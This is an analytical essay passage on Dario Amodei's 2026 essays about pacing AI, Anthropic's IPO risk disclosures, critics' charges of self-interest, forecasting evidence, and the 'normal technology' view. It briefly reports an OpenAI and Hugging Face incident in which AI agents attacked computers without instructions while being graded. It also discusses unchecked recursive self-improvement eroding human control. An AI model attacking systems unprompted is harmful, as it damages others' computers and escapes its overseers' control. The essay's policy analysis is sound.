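In the November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI can bring "great good *and* great ill", much like the human mind. He argues that the risks depend on how developers train and test their models and on how societies govern them, not on a roll of "cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He says the right choices can make the risks "very small", which is a stronger form of his 2024 leverage argument. He now proposes a generally slower pace at the frontier and laws requiring risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators,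 and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still calls a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that the most frustrating thing about Amodei's essays is that he feels obliged to open with AI's great potential and asserts that all will be well if everyone does their job. This is a little unfair about the benefits, since Amodei argued for them at length in 2024. The criticism applies better to "very small", because Amodei names the choices that matter but doesn't show that good choices would be enough.

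### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic offered its shares to the public in November 2026. Its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026), dated 26 October, again pairs AI's benefits with its risks. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes a letter to prospective shareholders in which the founders say they set up the company largely to "help the world realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers". *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (Turner, 2026) quotes passages on how AI may cure cancer, Alzheimer's and heart disease, and how criminals may use it to design biological weapons.

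The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing runs to 69,800 words, which Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, compares with 15,600 in Meta's filing. By Ortutay's count, the section fills 93 of 335 pages, or 28%, while risks take up an eighth of *Machines of Loving Grace*. Anthropic warns in the filing that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as reported by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. In 2024, a LessWrong user had complained that the company avoided such language.

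The length is little evidence of candour, though. American law requires companies to disclose what could hurt an investment, and listing one more danger has almost no downside, while leaving one out can lead to a lawsuit. The requirement also shapes what Anthropic says. For instance, after warning about AI that advances faster than its safeguards, it adds that this could adversely affect its business. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complained that the company says little about the risks to everyone else, and proposed that AI companies write a second prospectus for the public.

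In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) makes a drinking game of Anthropic's promises to maximise the upside and minimise the downside. He finds that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. He also reports that its core business plan is recursive self-improvement, without which it expects to lose to its rivals. A month earlier, Amodei had written that companies must pursue recursive self-improvement very carefully, "if at all". The two statements put very different weight on the danger, though they are compatible if Anthropic wants everyone to slow down but will not do so alone, which is how Mowshowitz reads its position on pacing.

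### The objection from self-interest

Critics suspect the pairing is good marketing, because saying that AI could cure cancer or end civilisation makes Anthropic's models look important. Ortutay writes that AI's enormous risk and enormous potential are together, in some ways, Anthropic's "main selling point", because Anthropic courts business customers as the responsible company. Quartz said the January essay "reads as a positioning statement". d'Ancona (2026), in *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, argued that the company's share sale and the pace of its technology are hastening the catastrophe it claims to be averting.

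Others suspect Amodei of wanting rules that protect Anthropic from competition. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November proposals "regulatory capture", the steering of regulation by an industry to its own advantage. Such rules could plausibly protect Anthropic, because testing and audits cost a newcomer a much larger share of its revenue than they cost a large company. The computing threshold in Amodei's June proposal would exempt small developers, but any newcomer that wanted to compete with Anthropic would have to exceed it.

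Sacks had answered the September essay within days. According to Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, he told the companies to slow down, since they are the frontier, and to stop pretending they needed permission. Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, thought this exposed the companies. It is a fair challenge to a company that says the danger is urgent. Amodei's answer is that a careful company that slows alone hands the lead to less careful ones, and that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. That may well be true, but a company that simply did not want to slow down would give the same answer. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported a chilly reception for his proposals outside Anthropic, although Amodei notes that a White House accord recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators.

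Amodei anticipated the suspicion in 2024, when he said he had spoken little about the benefits partly because he disliked "talking your book". This responds to the charge that he oversells AI's promise, but not to the charge that he oversells its dangers, which he has continued to discuss. It also fits his later conduct less well, since he now opens essays on risk with the diseases AI may cure while his company sells shares. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Ojha sees him as someone close to the technology who feels obliged to describe what is coming, rather than someone protecting his market position. Ojha's evidence is that Amodei takes opposing arguments seriously and admits where he could be wrong, though a skilled advocate would do that too.

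Amodei's work on AI's risks in 2016, years before he had a company to promote, is better evidence. The prospectus also counts against the simplest version of the marketing theory. If talking about danger helped sell shares, Anthropic should have emphasized it to investors, yet Zvi thought Anthropic tried to sound as much like a normal company as possible. Anthropic may still have tailored its message to its audience.

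The most useful evidence would be sacrifices that a company interested only in profit would refuse to make. Amodei says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, and links to one of his own posts in support. To check this, outsiders would need the dates and sums, and a way to tell a sacrifice from a decision that made commercial sense anyway. Embedded evaluators could supply part of this if they are free to publish findings that embarrass the company. It would also help if Anthropic said in advance which test results would make it stop, because saying it would stop commits it to very little unless the conditions are known.

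Internal records could show whether Anthropic's leaders describe the danger to each other as they do in public. They might also settle whether someone "orchestrated" the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, which set off the September debate. Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reports that Sacks suggested this. If it is true, there should be messages that show it.

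## Whether most people do underestimate both

Amodei's claim is hard to test as worded because it is about how good or bad the outcomes could be, not how likely they are. Someone who has heard that AI might kill everyone already knows how bad the worst case is, but may still underestimate the risk by putting the chance at one in a million even if the true chance were one in ten.

Underestimating how soon powerful AI will arrive could lead someone to underestimate both its benefits and its risks. Suppose a civil servant thinks there is a 10% chance that powerful AI will arrive within ten years. If it does, she expects a 60% chance of great benefit and a 10% chance of catastrophe. She then learns that AI is progressing much faster than she thought, and raises her estimate of the chance that it will arrive within ten years to 50%.

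| Overall chance within ten years | If powerful AI has a 10% chance | If powerful AI has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Great benefit | 6% | 30% |
| Catastrophe | 1% | 5% |

She underestimated both because she underestimated what AI would soon be able to do. She could make this mistake without being biased for or against AI. When she corrects it, her estimate of each outcome's probability rises fivefold, but she still thinks great benefit is six times as likely as catastrophe, so she has no new reason to become an optimist or a pessimist.

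The ratio stays the same only if her other two figures don't change. If faster progress leaves less time to make AI safe, she might raise the chance of catastrophe, given powerful AI, from 10% to 15%. The overall chance of catastrophe would then be 7.5%, and great benefit would be only four times as likely. She could also be right about when powerful AI will come but wrong about what it would do. Past forecasts can test her view of AI's abilities, but not yet her view of how powerful AI would affect a whole society.

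### Forecasts of what AI can do

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but were still too slow. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic: what they expected in six months tended to take between 6 and 18. Todd gives these examples, including two of his own forecasts:

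| Forecast | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI scores 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 94% by September 2026 |
| AI scores 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| AI completes three-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic together earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
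| AI solves an open mathematical problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054 | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers | Apparently in September 2026 |

The last error, about the Millennium Prize problems, is the most striking. These are seven famous problems, each with a million-dollar prize. The researchers answered the survey in December 2024, and Todd writes that less than two years later, AI seems to have solved one of the problems, although formal validation could take several years. Todd, who was more optimistic about AI than most people, had given this only a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

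Forecasters didn't always guess too low. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Forecasts for three other tests were also close or fairly close. The clear miss was Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where AI beat the median forecast by 20 percentage points.

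Other forecasts have been too high. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five predictions that had come due by September 2026, of which four failed. The failures include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Amodei's that it would write 90% of code by then. The site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, which are likely to be exaggerated. Amodei's was also more premature than mistaken. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and a leading critic of predictions of imminent superintelligence, has since written that AI produces nearly all the code at many companies. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) distinguishes the direction of AI progress from its speed and scale, and in these terms Amodei was right about the direction but wrong about the speed.

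METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks models can complete, based on how long those tasks take a skilled person. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

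Two reanalyses support the trend but not the exact figures. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes AI's early progress less impressive than it looked, but not its progress on longer tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would turn a 27-hour horizon into about 12 or 62 hours.

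AI does much worse on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives data on how the company's own researchers use AI agents. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents finished, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. Since 46% is nearly half, the time horizon for this work is probably a few hours, far below METR's 27 hours. The agents also failed 75% of the complex coding tasks in one category.

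Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses a stricter standard, an 80% success rate. His estimates from company data imply that AI could reliably do real tasks of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The extrapolated horizon he compares them with is 26.7 hours, which is 133 and 177 times longer. METR did not measure that horizon. Naam reconstructs it from a broader index, so the ratios are better evidence about extrapolations than about METR's tests. Some real tasks may also be impossible for anyone, an objection that Naam discusses. Even so, a system that can reliably do 12-minute tasks is far from one that can work alone for days.

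Todd and Naam disagree about *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI soon takes over AI research. Todd reports that events have moved 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario, and that its revenue forecast was too low. Naam finds that the scenario overstates, by a factor of more than 100, the length of tasks that AI can do reliably at OpenAI. Both could be right, because customers may pay a lot for AI that often fails if they can spot the failures easily.

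AI has improved fastest at work that a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speedup mainly in measures of programming and mathematics, and it may not extend to other fields. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Most forecasters clearly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, but it is much less clear that they underestimated its judgment about what to study, which Amodei's virtual biologist would need.

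### What the public expects

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the general public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and can do years of research in months or even days. This is close to what Amodei calls powerful AI, but it also includes capable robots.

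The public gave the rapid scenario an average chance of 18%, compared with 14% from economists and 13% from superforecasters. If these figures are too low, both expert groups underestimate the scenario more than the public does, on average. However, the public sample consisted of only 401 people who joined through a paid survey platform, and they may have been more interested in the subject than most.

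All the groups expected the American economy to grow by about 2.5% a year up to 2030, close to its present rate. They expected faster growth in the rapid scenario, but far less than the 10% a year Amodei has talked about. For the late 2040s, the median forecast in that scenario was 3.5% a year among economists, 4.5% among the public and 5.3% among AI experts. Over ten years, an economy growing at 3.5% a year becomes 41% larger, while one growing at 10% becomes 159% larger.

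These forecasts already assume very capable AI, so evidence of greater abilities wouldn't close the gap. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree mainly about how such AI would affect the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive. The economists expected modest growth because of slow adoption, the precedent of past technologies, government policy and shortages of infrastructure. They may be wrong, but they have considered the possibility that Amodei thinks people overlook.

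Growth is also a poor measure of some of the benefits he predicts. A cheap cure for Alzheimer's could spare millions of people great suffering and add little to national income, because it would replace years of expensive care. So someone who forecasts 2.5% growth might still expect such a cure.

Many people already worry about AI, but they may still underestimate some of its risks, because worry isn't an estimate of probability and can be about many things. A parent who worries a great deal about chatbots and homework may never have considered that AI could help someone make a biological weapon, so she could overestimate the first danger and underestimate the second. Karger and colleagues asked about growth, jobs and inequality, so their results can't establish what people believe about catastrophe.

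People have overestimated some smaller risks and underestimated others. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not happened, but that AI companions, and the harm flattering chatbots did to some users' mental health, had surprised most observers.

Showing that people underestimate the largest risks also requires a correct figure to compare their estimates with, and nobody has one. If Amodei's 25% chance of things going really badly is right, someone who says 5% is underestimating the risk, while someone who says 50% is overestimating it. His complaint about policymakers who deny that AI poses any risk is easier to defend, because a single serious failure shows that the risk is not zero.

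### Benefits and harms so far

AI's results in mathematics are the best evidence that people underestimated the upside. Todd writes that by October 2026, AI had solved hundreds more important open problems. Until recently, most AI researchers expected that AI would be unable to do such work for decades.

AI has produced nothing comparable in medicine. A mathematician can check a proof by hand or with a computer, but a new drug has to work in cells, animals and patients. A drug that entered the usual seven-to-eight-year approval process in 2024 would finish it in 2031 or 2032. The lack of AI cures in 2026 is therefore weak evidence against Amodei, who expected biology to be slower for these reasons. But the mathematical results are also weak evidence for his medical predictions, because mathematics has almost none of the obstacles that make those predictions doubtful.

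The economic evidence is mixed too. AI companies' revenue has grown faster than superforecasters expected, and people used AI for 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, more than the 4% most forecasters had expected. But revenue doesn't measure whether AI makes customers more profitable. Todd agrees with most forecasters that AI has not yet had large effects on economic output or employment.

As for harms, the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident that alarmed Amodei in 2026 showed that anyone who thought AI agents would never attack computers without instructions was wrong. But one incident isn't enough to establish how often agents behave this way, whether developers can fix the problem, or whether a stronger system would do the same on a scale that people couldn't stop.

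To derive a probability of catastrophe from the incident, someone would have to estimate each of these. A rise in the number of incidents wouldn't be enough either, because it could mean that AI is becoming less safe, that more people are using it, or that researchers are looking harder for failures.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor think both the great hopes and the great fears about AI are exaggerated. The Knight First Amendment Institute published their essay *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so by "normal" they don't mean unimportant. They object to utopian and dystopian visions that treat AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent.

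Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argue that a more capable AI model changes society only after a long series of steps. *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides Narayanan made for the World Bank, divides these steps into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, some people start using them, and then people and organisations adapt how they work. The later stages depend on habits, laws and institutions, so a better model doesn't necessarily speed them up. Narayanan and Kapoor say that both benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, so society has time and many opportunities to influence the result.

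This is mostly a disagreement with Amodei about speed. Electricity eventually changed almost everything, and someone who expects the same of AI may accept that its upside is radical but reject a compressed 21st century. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) links to *Machines of Loving Grace* as an example of the belief that superintelligence will sweep aside every bottleneck. That is unfair to Amodei, who lists five kinds of bottleneck and rejects instant transformation. But unlike Kapoor and his colleagues, he expects AI to find ways around most bottlenecks within a decade.

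Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to become far more capable than it is today, so high test scores and longer time horizons are no evidence against their thesis. The proofs don't refute it either, since a proof is finished once someone has checked it, whether or not society adapts. The LessWrong reply *AI is not normal technology* suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, but even if that's right, it doesn't make the thesis false.

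The effects of adopting AI are better evidence, and software is the most advanced case. In an online note, Narayanan recalls that many people expected output to soar and programmers to become obsolete once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many companies have reached that point, and neither has happened. They release software moderately faster, and he thinks it is unclear whether users are much better off. He expects people to keep doing the tasks that are hard to specify, and these tasks to limit how fast the whole process can go. This supports his view more directly than the lack of a wider economic boom, because Amodei's five to ten years begin only once powerful AI exists.

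The speed of adoption is some evidence against their view, since AI revenue and the use of AI at work both exceeded forecasters' expectations. But 5.7% of work tasks is a small share, so adoption can be faster than expected and still slower than Amodei's claim requires.

Their argument is weaker for some risks. A cure has to pass through laboratories, regulators, factories and hospitals before it helps many people, but a criminal with a capable model doesn't need their cooperation. The Hugging Face incident is evidence against the claim that risks arise only at deployment, because the agents did their damage while a program was grading them, apparently before any customer was involved. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that connecting agents to the internet is a kind of deployment, and that society can prepare for such attacks. They call this preparation resilience and want much more of it.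 It would help, but slow institutions may not have it in place before an attack.

If slow adoption delays benefits more than it delays dangers, people could overestimate the benefits of AI without overestimating the risks. In the example with a 50% chance of powerful AI, suppose that slow adoption cuts the chance that powerful AI brings great benefit within ten years from 60% to 30%, but leaves the chance that it brings catastrophe at 10%. The overall chances are then 15% and 5%, so great benefit is only three times as likely as catastrophe. Someone who had expected 30% and 5% would have overestimated the benefit and been right about the risk.

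In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan says the framework holds unless something like recursive self-improvement causes a sudden break with the past. He still doubts that any milestone inside a company would suddenly put everyone out of work. In his note, he warns that a fully automated loop, in which AI improves itself without human involvement, could upset the balance between human control and AI capability. He thinks regulators should focus on that loop.

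Outsiders can't yet tell how close Anthropic is to the break Narayanan has in mind. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research, and Newsroom America puts the possible effect at a doubling of the pace of progress. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors, and METR adds that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations. A steady doubling would fit five years of progress into two and a half. That is fast, but Narayanan's break would require the pace to keep rising as each generation of AI builds a better one with less and less human help.
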